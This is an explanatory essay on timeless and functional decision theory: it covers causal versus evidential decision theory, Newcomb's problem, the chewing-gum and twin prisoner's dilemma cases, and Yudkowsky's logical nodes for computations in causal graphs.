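# Timeless Decision Theory and Functional Decision Theory: The Decision-Maker as a Logical Node

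## What disagreement about rational choice were these theories meant to settle?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the acts open to her, given what she believes and wants. Since the 1970s, decision theorists have disagreed on the basic question of whether she should do whatever she can expect to have the best effects or whatever she would be most glad to learn she had done. The two rules lead to the same act in most choices, but they differ in a small family of puzzles where an act is a sign of some good or bad state of affairs but does not cause it.

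Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are attempts to replace causal and evidential decision theory with a third rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a long paper from the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Nate Soares presented its successor, FDT, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In both theories, the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best results, whereas in the older theories she evaluates physical acts.

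### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

Nearly everyone in the dispute starts from the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. She gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if she performs the act. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who values chocolate ice cream at 10, vanilla at 5 and no ice cream at 0. She should swap a 10% chance of chocolate, which has an expected utility of 1, for a 30% chance of vanilla, which has an expected utility of 1.5.

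The difficulty is how to interpret "if she performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or not, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whatever he does. The weight on each outcome has to depend on the act, which leaves the question of how it should depend on it.

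Probability theory has a ready-made answer in conditional probability. P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given act a, is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses these weights:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

This sorts out the student, since passing is likelier given study. But conditional probability measures evidence, and evidence need not follow influence. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. Heads on the next toss is now somewhat more likely, although the first toss did nothing to bring it about. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore replaces the conditional probability with one that tracks only what the act brings about:

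EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Philosophers have defined this second kind of probability in several ways. In a 1972 letter, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that the outcome *would* follow if the agent *were* to act, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. The "do" in the formula comes from a later approach, the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which both TDT and FDT build on.

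### Causal graphs, screening off and intervention

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, with no loops. In a standard example that Yudkowsky borrows, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether the sidewalk is slippery.

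season → rain → wet → slippery

season → sprinkler → wet

Each node carries a table of probabilities given its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. To get the probability of a complete state of affairs, one multiplies along the graph:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

In Yudkowsky's example, the probability that it is summer is 25%. A summer day has an 80% chance of being dry, and the sprinkler has a 30% chance of running in summer. On a dry summer day with the sprinkler running, the sidewalk has a 99% chance of being wet, and a wet sidewalk has an 80% chance of being slippery. Multiplying these probabilities gives a little under 5% for the whole combination.

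The formula's term for wetness includes rain and the sprinkler but not the season. Omitting the season makes a claim about the world that could be false, namely that once we know whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran, learning the season gives us no more information about whether the sidewalk is wet. In other words, rain and the sprinkler together *screen off* the season from wetness. In general, A screens off B from C when learning B gives someone who already knows A no further information about C.

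Now compare two people. One looks out of the window, sees a wet sidewalk, and raises her estimate that it has rained. The other empties a bucket of water onto the sidewalk. He too now knows that the sidewalk is wet, but he has learned nothing about the weather. Pearl's do operation captures his position. To compute what follows from do(wet), we delete the arrows into "wet", set that variable by hand, and recompute only what lies downstream:

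P(season, rain, sprinkler, slippery | do(wet)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(slippery | wet)

The factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler) has been removed, so rain keeps the probability it had before the bucket, and only the probability of slipperiness changes. An agent who follows CDT treats her own act as something she sets from outside, the way the second man treats the wet sidewalk. An agent who follows EDT reasons like the woman at the window and treats her act as evidence about everything related to it, including its causes.

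The two calculations give the same numbers when an act correlates with other things only because it causes them. In each of the three puzzles below, the act correlates with something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known of them, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, put the million in box B if and only if it forecast one-boxing, and left. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of the predictor's past forecasts have been right.

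| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that dollars stand for utility and that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent considers how likely the box is to be full given each act, which is 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
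- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, and by a wide margin.

A causal agent first draws a causal graph. In it, her disposition, an earlier state of her mind, leads to both the prediction and her act, and the prediction fixes the contents of box B. No arrow runs from the act to the box. When she evaluates do(one box), she cuts the arrow from disposition to act, and the probability that box B is full stays at its previous value, p.

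- One box: $1,000,000p
- Two boxes: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p, so she doesn't need to know p. This is *dominance* reasoning, by which one should choose an act over another if it is better in every possible state and the choice cannot affect which state obtains. The argument is the same whether the predictor is 99% or 100% accurate.

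Each side understands the other's reasoning, which makes the disagreement odd. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, quotes Nozick's remark that the right choice is obvious to almost everyone, but people "seem to divide almost evenly" over which it is. Newcomb himself said he would take only box B. One-boxers often point out that they end up with the million, and two-boxers answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrationality.

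### The chewing-gum problem

If Newcomb's problem were the only puzzle, one might settle for EDT and the million dollars. The usual reason for not doing so is a second type of case, which Yudkowsky calls Solomon's problem after an example of Gibbard and Harper's about King Solomon. Yudkowsky's own version concerns chewing gum. (A more common version has a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. He avoided it because smoking really does cause cancer, and readers tend to let what they know about the world override the terms of a puzzle.)

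A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then finds the reason. A gene, CGTA, makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself is protective, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria. The death rates are these:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
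| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

In each row the chewers do better. Should someone who does not know whether she has the gene chew gum?

To work through the case, we need to know how common the gene is, which the table doesn't show. (In Yudkowsky's first study, 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers die, but no mixture of the rows above can produce those figures, since they imply death rates of at most 89% for chewers and at least 11% for non-chewers.) For illustration, we assume that half of all people carry the gene, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers do.

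The evidential agent updates her belief about her own genes on the act she is considering. If she chews, she is probably a carrier.

- Chew: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% ≈ 85% risk of death
- Abstain: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% ≈ 15% risk of death

She abstains from chewing. The causal agent draws a graph with arrows from gene to chewing, from gene to abscess, and from chewing to abscess. When she evaluates her options, she removes the arrow from gene to chewing, so her probability of carrying the gene stays at one half whether or not she chews.

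- Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% risk of death
- Abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% risk of death

The causal agent chews the gum, and in this case most people agree with her. The evidential agent gives up an effective medicine to avoid the bad news that taking it would bring, even though refusing the medicine doesn't change her genes.

Defenders of EDT can reply with the "tickle defence" of Ellery Eells (1984), which relies on screening off. A carrier presumably feels an urge to chew gum. Once the agent has noticed the urge, or its absence, she already has whatever evidence about the gene her decision could have supplied. The act itself carries no further bad news, so she can compare the two columns within a row and chew. This is a good reply for agents who can read their own motives. For those who can't, Eells extended it by having the agent make a tentative decision, treat that decision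 as evidence, reconsider, and repeat until her view settles. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees that the procedure ever stops. More importantly here, Eells himself concluded that an evidential agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so she chews the gum but misses out on the million.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The third puzzle has no predictor. This matters because predictors who are right 99% of the time are rare, and one might suspect that Newcomb's problem is hard because its setting is strange. In the third puzzle, two people in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The two are psychological twins, who know that they both reason in the same way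 from the same considerations.

Each twin faces the same four payoffs as in the table for Newcomb's problem, with "my twin cooperates" in place of "box B full". If the twin is certain to make the same choice, the evidential agent compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. The causal agent notes that her choice cannot affect her twin's. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the probability that her twin cooperates, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and both leave with $1,000.

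The philosopher David Lewis held that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, redescribes the prisoner's choice as whether to take a thousand dollars. The prisoner also receives a million, but only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand. Newcomb's agent faces the same choice, except that her million depends on a prediction of what she will do. Lewis observes that one way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The replica could be a physical duplicate or a computer simulation. Another prisoner who thinks as she does can also serve as the replica.

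The replica doesn't have to be good, either. With a million and a thousand at stake, EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the agent thinks the process is right more than 50.05% of the time, on average across her two options. (At accuracy q, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when 1,000,000q exceeds 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000.) That is barely better than a coin toss, so many ordinary dilemmas between people who think somewhat alike would count as Newcomb problems. Lewis thought it rational to defect and to take both boxes, no matter how good the replica is. But his argument also implies that anyone who one-boxes because the predictor is reliable should cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner.

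### Nozick's challenge

Many people want to take one box and also chew the gum. Neither theory allows both (setting aside the tickle defence, which allows only the gum). Nozick saw the difficulty in 1969. He favoured two-boxing, though he said he did not expect his arguments to convince one-boxers. He asked them what difference between the cases justifies rejecting the dominant act in Newcomb's problem, when they agree that one should perform it in cases like the chewing-gum one even though it is bad news.

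Most two-boxers think there is no relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and the gene case. Gibbard and Harper wrote that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon". On a graph of physical events, they seem to be right. In both cases an earlier condition of the agent, her disposition or her gene, influences her act and also determines whether something very good or very bad awaits her, and in both cases the do operation cuts the link between that condition and the act. Nozick was more cautious. He warned two-boxers not to assume they had won just because their opponents had no reply, since anyone who uses a clear case to argue for a verdict on an unclear one must still explain why only one of them is clear.

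Yudkowsky's first evidence that Newcomb's problem differs from the gum problem is how a causal agent would behave if she could bind herself in advance. Before the predictor examined her, she would gladly commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. She would see no point in committing to abstain from gum, because she would lose its protection without changing her genes. The two problems therefore differ in a respect that matters to CDT. This doesn't answer Nozick, though, because a causal theorist can accept all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the position, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box when the time comes.

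A one-boxer therefore needs a difference between Newcomb's problem and the gene or lesion cases that still holds once the boxes are on the table and the predictor has left. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is in how the correlation arises. The predictor made its forecast by modelling the agent's reasoning and working out where it would lead, whereas a gene or a lesion models nothing. TDT was the first attempt to represent that difference in the causal graph itself.

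## How can the result of a computation be a node in a causal graph?

Every node in the graphs so far has stood for something physical, such as rain, a gene or the contents of a box. In his 2010 report, Yudkowsky adds nodes that stand for the results of calculations. TDT needs them because it treats an agent's decision as the result of a calculation. His argument for adding them starts from a rule about correlation that every causal graph must satisfy, and it does not depend on anything about decisions.

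### Correlations need an explanation

The rule is the *Markov condition*. To state it, we write a causal graph as a list of structural equations, one for each variable. Each equation determines a variable's value from its parents' values and an *error term*, which stands for everything else that affects the variable, including anything we don't know, such as how a die landed. The equations are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in the error terms. The Markov condition requires these terms to be independent, meaning that learning some of them gives no information about the rest.

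Yudkowsky illustrates what happens when a graph breaks the rule. Someone rolls a die, writes down the result, and sends sealed copies to Outer Mongolia and Neptune. In each place, a recipient rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. Suppose we draw an arrow from each local die to the local sum but leave the envelope number out of the graph. The graph then has two unconnected halves, which wrongly implies that the sums are independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope must contain at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. The envelope number is an error term shared by both sums. We can fix the graph by giving that number its own node, with an arrow to each sum. Once we know the number, the sums are independent, because only the two local dice remain uncertain.

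People rely on this rule well beyond decision theory. Papineau (2025) describes the Markov condition as the usual form of the principle researchers use to infer causal connections from correlations. Yudkowsky remarks that if two coins in distant places landed the same way a thousand times in a row, nobody would accept the correlation as unexplained. We would look for an influence of one coin on the other, or for a common cause.

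### The two calculators

The next example uses calculators instead of envelopes. A factory makes two calculators, and someone takes one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune and sets both to multiply 678 by 987. Both will display the result at 5pm on Tuesday, so no signal from either machine can reach the other in time to affect it. Before then, an observer inspects both machines transistor by transistor until she is satisfied that each will multiply correctly. She doesn't work out the product herself, but a source she trusts then tells her that it is either 669186 or 669168. She has no reason to favour either number, so she gives each a probability of 50%.

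An ordinary causal graph of the situation contains only the physical objects:

factory → Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display

factory → Neptunian calculator → Neptunian display

Write C_M and C_N for the states of the two calculators and O_M and O_N for what they display. Each display has a single parent, and the observer has inspected both parents. Given what she knows, the graph makes the displays independent:

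P(O_M, O_N | C_M, C_N) = P(O_M | C_M, C_N) · P(O_N | C_M, C_N)

Each factor on the right is 50%, so every combination of readings gets 25%, including those in which two machines that work correctly get different answers to the same multiplication.

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Ordinary graph | Sensible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | about 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | near 0% |
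| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | near 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | about 50% |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show that nobody would act on the third column. The observer would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168, since each is worth $5 to her. She would not pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both happen, although at a probability of 25% it would be worth $25. But she would pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if *at least one* happens. The ordinary graph gives this a 75% chance, which would make the ticket worth about $1.58 and the purchase a mistake. In fact, she can't lose as long as the machines work, because the Mongolian display wins the bet if the product is 669186 and the Neptunian one wins it if the product is 669168.

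### Adding the logical node

The graph already includes a common cause, the factory that made both calculators, and this explains why the two machines are alike. But the observer has already seen how each machine works and what it will multiply, so the factory's history can't add anything to what the observer knows about them.

Yudkowsky put this point most clearly in an earlier post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), in which the planets are Mars and Venus and the calculation is 123 × 456. If we read a letter before someone copies it and seals the copies in two envelopes, we know what both envelopes contain. But we can observe two calculators completely before they leave Earth and still not know what they will show, and our uncertainty about one display is still correlated with our uncertainty about the other. The rules of causal graphs don't allow this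 correlation if we have observed every common ancestor of the two displays, unless we have also observed a common effect of the two, and here there is none. We have already observed all the physical common ancestors, so there must be another that we haven't observed.

He therefore adds a node, O_P, for the output of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. This is a *logical node*. The whole graph, with F for the factory, becomes:

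F = f₁(u₁)

C_M = f₂(F)

C_N = f₃(F)

O_P = f₄(u₄)

O_M = f₅(O_P, C_M)

O_N = f₆(O_P, C_N)

The error term u₁ represents what the observer doesn't know about the factory, and u₄ represents her uncertainty about the product, with probability 1/2 on each candidate. The two terms are independent, as the Markov condition requires. In the last two equations, each display depends on its calculator and on the true product, so a working calculator with these settings shows the value of O_P.

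To find the probability of a pair of readings, we go through the possible values of O_P and add up the results. For the mismatched pair that caused the trouble:

P(O_M = 669186, O_N = 669168 | C_M, C_N) = 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0

The first term covers the case in which the product is 669186, so the Mongolia display is certain to show that number and the Neptune display is certain not to show the other. The second term covers the case in which the product is the other number. The probability that both displays show 669186 is 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 50%. Each display on its own still has a 50% chance of showing either number, so the new node changes only the correlation between them.

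Real machines occasionally fail, and the graph can account for this. If each calculator has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong candidate, the mismatched pair has a probability of 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%. O_P also behaves most like an ordinary hidden cause when machines can fail. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working on 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. We would treat the three readings as evidence about a single underlying answer. If those two numbers were equally likely beforehand and each machine had the same 1% chance of showing the wrong one, the readings would make 56,088 about 99% likely.

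Nobody observes O_P itself, which makes it a *latent* node. The observer could learn the product from a pocket calculator, from pencil and paper, or by multiplying in her head, but each of these is a physical process that she believes matches the computation. Its result gives her information about O_P, which in turn gives her information about the two displays. When she sees 669186 on the display in Mongolia, she can therefore infer what the one on Neptune shows long before light could travel between them. The observation changes only her beliefs, as when someone opens a box, finds one black sock of a pair, and concludes that the other sock, now at Proxima Centauri, is black too.

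The node has to stand for a *computation*, not an *algorithm*. In Yudkowsky's usage, an algorithm is a template whose output can vary with its inputs and parameters, such as "multiply by X". Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a computation, which has one fixed output. His argument assumes that the same computation has the same output wherever it runs, which isn't true of an algorithm. If O_P stood for multiplication in general, and someone reset the calculator on Neptune to 678 × 988, the graph would require the two displays to agree when they should differ.

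The argument rules out the obvious alternatives. An arrow from one display to the other would conflict with physics, because nothing can travel between them in time. Pearl's notation allows the error terms of the displays to stay correlated, marked with a dashed line, but then the probability of a pair of readings could no longer be found by multiplying along the graph. The remaining alternative is to deny that the observer should be uncertain, since she has everything she needs to work out the product. O_P is for reasoners who can't or don't work everything out. Yudkowsky grants that a *logically omniscient* reasoner, who knew everything that follows from her beliefs, would have no use for the node because she would never be unsure of a calculation.

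Yudkowsky contrasts computations with dice. He claims that someone who has completely observed a die's physical circumstances can learn nothing more about how it will land from events elsewhere, even if she can't compute the result. That seems too strong, because she could learn a good deal from a computer that simulated the throw from the same starting conditions. If so, logical nodes have a wider use than his example suggests, since we may need one whenever we know how a process starts but can't work out how it ends.

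### Probabilities for facts that are already settled

Some statisticians would object to the observer's 50%. They would say that the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number, not a random variable, so it either equals 669186 or it doesn't, and talk of probability is nonsense.

Yudkowsky's first reply comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose a churning barrel contains 30 red balls and 10 white ones. The laws of motion may already determine which ball will come out next, but we say it has a 75% chance of being red because nobody can keep track of the collisions. On this view, a probability measures someone's ignorance, and a person can be ignorant of the result of a multiplication just as they can be ignorant of a ball's color. Yudkowsky adds that he tossed a coin to decide which candidate answer to print first. A critic who accepts a 50% chance that the first-printed number is correct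 will find it hard to reject a 50% chance that 669186 is correct, since 669186 is the first-printed number.

Yudkowsky's second reply is specific to decision theory. An agent who has to act must weigh the possible outcomes, and the weights in the expected utility formula must be numbers. He offers a choice between two gambles. In the first, someone shoots you if the product is 669186. In the second, someone shoots you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which has a probability of 1/16. A sensible person with no other information takes the first gamble, and a long series of such choices would show that her probability for 669186 is close to 50%. He allows that decision theorists might give up probabilities if someone found a better rule that used another measure of belief.

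However, the chooser can rule out one of the two candidates by multiplying the last digits. Because 8 × 7 = 56, the product must end in 6, and only one candidate does. The first gamble therefore means certain death, and the second, with its one chance in sixteen, is the better choice. Nothing in the world has changed, and she has received no new evidence, but her 50% was reasonable only before she did this multiplication. The argument doesn't specify how much of the multiplication she should do before she chooses.

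Her condition is called *logical uncertainty*, which *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. Standard probability theory leaves no room for it, because one must already know what a hypothesis implies to say how probable some evidence is on that hypothesis. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty in 1967, in a passage that *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes. He noted that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking points out that the problem applies to logical consequence as a whole.

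Yudkowsky also appeals to the *Dutch book* argument, according to which anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He is right that it applies to products as much as to anything else, but it also rules out uncertainty about them. If the observer pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the product is 669168, she is certain to lose her money, because arithmetic rules out that product. To avoid any sure loss, she would have to assign probability 1 to the true product, which is the omniscience he wants to do without. One strategy in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence* is to modify the betting game behind the argument so that it allows for degrees of incoherence.

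The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions what the evidence against omniscience is. Standard Bayesian theory gives every necessary truth a credence (a degree of belief) of 1, and he agrees that this seems wrong. But "credence" is a theoretical term, so we have to judge people's credences in such truths by what they say and do. They say they don't know the 12th digit of π, complain about correct change after miscounting it, and blunder at chess. He thinks it is too quick to treat people's saying they don't know such a truth as decisive evidence against the theory.

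These difficulties weaken the case for any particular probability, such as the 50%, more than the case for a logical node linking the displays. If the observer gives 669186 any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the ordinary graph gives a positive probability, p(1 − p), to the machines displaying 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune. She can tell that this is wrong without knowing the product, because she knows that both machines work correctly and are solving the same problem.

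### The charge of Platonism

Yudkowsky calls O_P the "Platonic output" of the computation, and his graph has arrows running from it to two physical screens, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Taken literally, this would make an abstract number a cause of what the screens display, alongside the batteries and transistors. Even philosophers who believe that numbers exist usually deny that they cause anything.

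Yudkowsky warns against reading the graph this way and says he makes no claim about whether computations have a Platonic existence. In his view, our *uncertainty* about the computation behaves like a cause, because it follows the same rules of dependence, inference and screening off as our uncertainty about physical causes. Calculators don't appear in fundamental physics either, yet a graph with a node labelled "calculator" can still give good predictions. The observer is uncertain about physical states, or which possible world she is in, and also about logical implications. Her logical uncertainty ranges over what Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher M. J. Cresswell, calls "impossible possible worlds". One such world, in which 678 × 987 is 669168, contains a contradiction, but she can reason about it sensibly until she finds the contradiction.

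This reply seems to be enough to defend the graph as a forecasting tool, because the observer only wants the right probability for each pair of readings, and including O_P gives her that. But people also use causal graphs to work out the effects of interventions, and here the reply is less complete. Applying the do operation to O_P means asking what the displays would show if 678 × 987 had a different value. Saying that the node represents our ignorance doesn't explain what that supposition means, and TDT makes the same kind of supposition about the agent's own computation whenever it evaluates a choice.

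### What these graphs represent badly

Yudkowsky admits that Bayesian networks, the probabilistic graphs that underlie causal ones, are "poorly suited for representing uncertainty about mathematical proofs". In the sidewalk graph, someone who knows that it has rained still can't be sure that the sidewalk is slippery, and she would be more confident if she learned that it was wet. A Bayesian network efficiently tracks this kind of uncertainty, which enters at every step. Now suppose that A implies B, B implies C, and C implies D. Anyone who knows A and can follow the implications already has a proof of D, so learning B or C wouldn't make them any more certain of it.

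He does identify some logical constraints that a network can incorporate. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If each implies the other, they have the same probability and may as well share a node, as 678 × 987 and 987 × 678 could. But he leaves it to future work to find an efficient way to combine uncertainty about proofs with uncertainty about physical mechanisms.

He also gives no method for choosing the prior probabilities of a logical node, and suggests for now that one "ask a human mathematician". In the calculator example, the observer's source helped by narrowing the answer down to two numbers. Symmetry can also help. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects most people to give a guess at the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π a probability of about 1/10. For most calculations, neither kind of help is available, and formal theories such as logical induction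 are attempts to specify how a limited reasoner should assign probabilities to them.

TDT also needs an account of how to draw the graph, and Yudkowsky lists gaps in his account in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. They include computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly. He replies that causal decision theorists usually take their counterfactuals as given, so TDT at least explains more than they do. He adds in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that existing algorithms can learn only small causal networks, even when all the nodes are physical, and he relies on human judgement to supply the rest.

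A later guide, Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, acknowledges that there is still no general algorithm for building causal models that include logical facts. It also doubts that the probability rules for causal models can handle logical correlations more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. The two calculators are an example of that simple case, but the correlation is more complicated when a predictor forecasts someone's choice without reproducing her reasoning step by step.

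## How does timeless decision theory choose an action?

So far an observer has used the logical node to predict what two machines will display. TDT also applies it to the agent who is choosing. She treats her own decision as the output of a computation and chooses by asking what would follow from each possible output. The comparison between making a decision and working out a sum is older than TDT, and two earlier writers used similar ideas to defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

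### Two forerunners

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C for cooperate or D for defect. Each friend's choice would be their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D.

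In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argues for sending C on the grounds that a valid argument must convince every ideal reasoner who considers it. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although no signal passes between them. If reasoning also determines the answer to his letter, all ideal reasoners who receive it will send the same one. Each will get $57 if they all cooperate or $19 if they all defect, so they should cooperate. He calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and can rely on the others to do so too. Randomising doesn't help them, because if two such players each cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p = 1.

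He held that the argument still works when the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes. Suppose the envelopes contain answers to 507 ÷ 13, and someone about to write 49 checks her work and corrects it to 39. She had believed the other envelopes contained 49 and now believes they contain 39, but she doesn't imagine that her correction changed them. A player who reasons her way from D to C should revise her beliefs about the other envelopes in the same way.

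Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors made $43 each and the cooperators $15. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. The argument concerns players who know they reason alike, so this result doesn't refute it. But Hofstadter offered no rule for a group in which some players may think alike and others don't. He also asked how much a player can *learn* about the other choices from her own. Someone who refuses protective gum because of what chewing would reveal about her genes is asking much the same question.

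In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) defends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. On his account, an act can be a means to an end that it doesn't cause. If defecting is the right choice for me, it is also right for another player in the same position, so my cooperating can be a means to her cooperating. He calls this relation "subjunctive" and connects it with Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

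Drescher also addressed the worry that treating decisions as calculations seems to leave nothing to choose. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argues that people are machines that make choices, and that they can do so even in a deterministic universe, without a free will exempt from its laws. It was harder to see why a subjunctive relation should count for more than a correlation. Chewing gum also correlates with the gene, but that isn't a good reason to abstain. TDT represents the subjunctive relation in a causal graph, where we can check which correlations it covers.

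### Andy's decision as a logical node

Yudkowsky's example in the 2010 report is an agent named Andy. A scan records Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., and a simulation that starts from the scan works out a choice. At 8 a.m. the real Andy makes his own choice. An ordinary causal graph of the situation has two branches:

Andy at 7 a.m. → simulated Andy → simulated choice

Andy at 7 a.m. → Andy at 8 a.m. → Andy's choice

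Imagine an observer who knows everything about Andy's state at 7 a.m. but hasn't worked out what he will decide. Like the observer of the two calculators, she still expects the two results to match, so the graph needs a logical node for the output of the computation that Andy and the simulation both carry out:

output of Andy's computation → simulated choice

output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

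Both choices depend on the new node in the same way. The node has no date and does not represent an event in the simulation or in Andy's head at 8 a.m.

Andy can draw this graph of himself. Even if he knew every detail of his starting state, he wouldn't yet know his decision, because he hasn't finished making it. Someone unsure of the product of two numbers can look it up or multiply by another method, but Andy finds out what his computation outputs by deliberating, which is the same as running the computation.

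In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that the theory merely postulates the answer he wants in Newcomb's problem, since changing the shared node changes every copy's choice. He replies that the problem's description requires the node. The predictor's act correlates with the agent's, lies in the past, and has no direct influence on her choice. The correlation persists even if she inspects her own source code before deciding. By the Markov condition, the two acts must have a common ancestor that she hasn't observed, and the output of her computation is the natural candidate. He invites critics to offer a different causal graph that fits the same facts.

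This is a good defence of the node. It gives Andy no reason yet to choose by supposing changes to it.

### What a causal agent imagines

A timeless decision diagram assigns probabilities to Andy's possible choices, but it does not specify which one he should make. A bookmaker could use the diagram to set odds on his choice. A causal decision theorist could accept every node and arrow in it and still apply the do operation to the physical act.

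Suppose Andy reasons this way in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills box B if the simulated Andy takes one box. To evaluate one-boxing, he cuts the arrows into his physical act and sets the act to "one box". This doesn't affect the logical node, the simulated choice, or the contents of the box, so their probabilities stay the same. If Andy thought it 90% likely that his computation would output "two boxes", he now imagines a 90% chance that the simulation takes two boxes while he takes one, even though both are supposed to be carrying out the same computation correctly.

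Yudkowsky objects that this imagined world is *visibly* inconsistent. Andy doesn't need to know the output of his computation to see that it can't have two different outputs, just as the observer could rule out mismatched calculators without multiplying. If he instead supposes that the computation outputs "one box", both he and the simulation take one box, and he can see nothing wrong. (That supposition may be impossible too, since the computation has only one output, but Andy can't tell until he has decided.)

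A causal theorist can reasonably reply that every intervention overrides some mechanism. When we computed do(wet) for the sidewalk, we ignored what rain and the sprinkler would have done to it. Similarly, do(one box) can describe a world in which Andy's computation outputs "two boxes" and a muscle spasm makes him take only one, so no computation has two outputs. But Andy wanted to know what would happen if he *decided* to take one box, and in the world with the spasm he decided to take both. This difference matters if we think a theory of choice should evaluate decisions rather than bodily movements, but the causal theorist can say that she was only ever asking about the effects of the movement.

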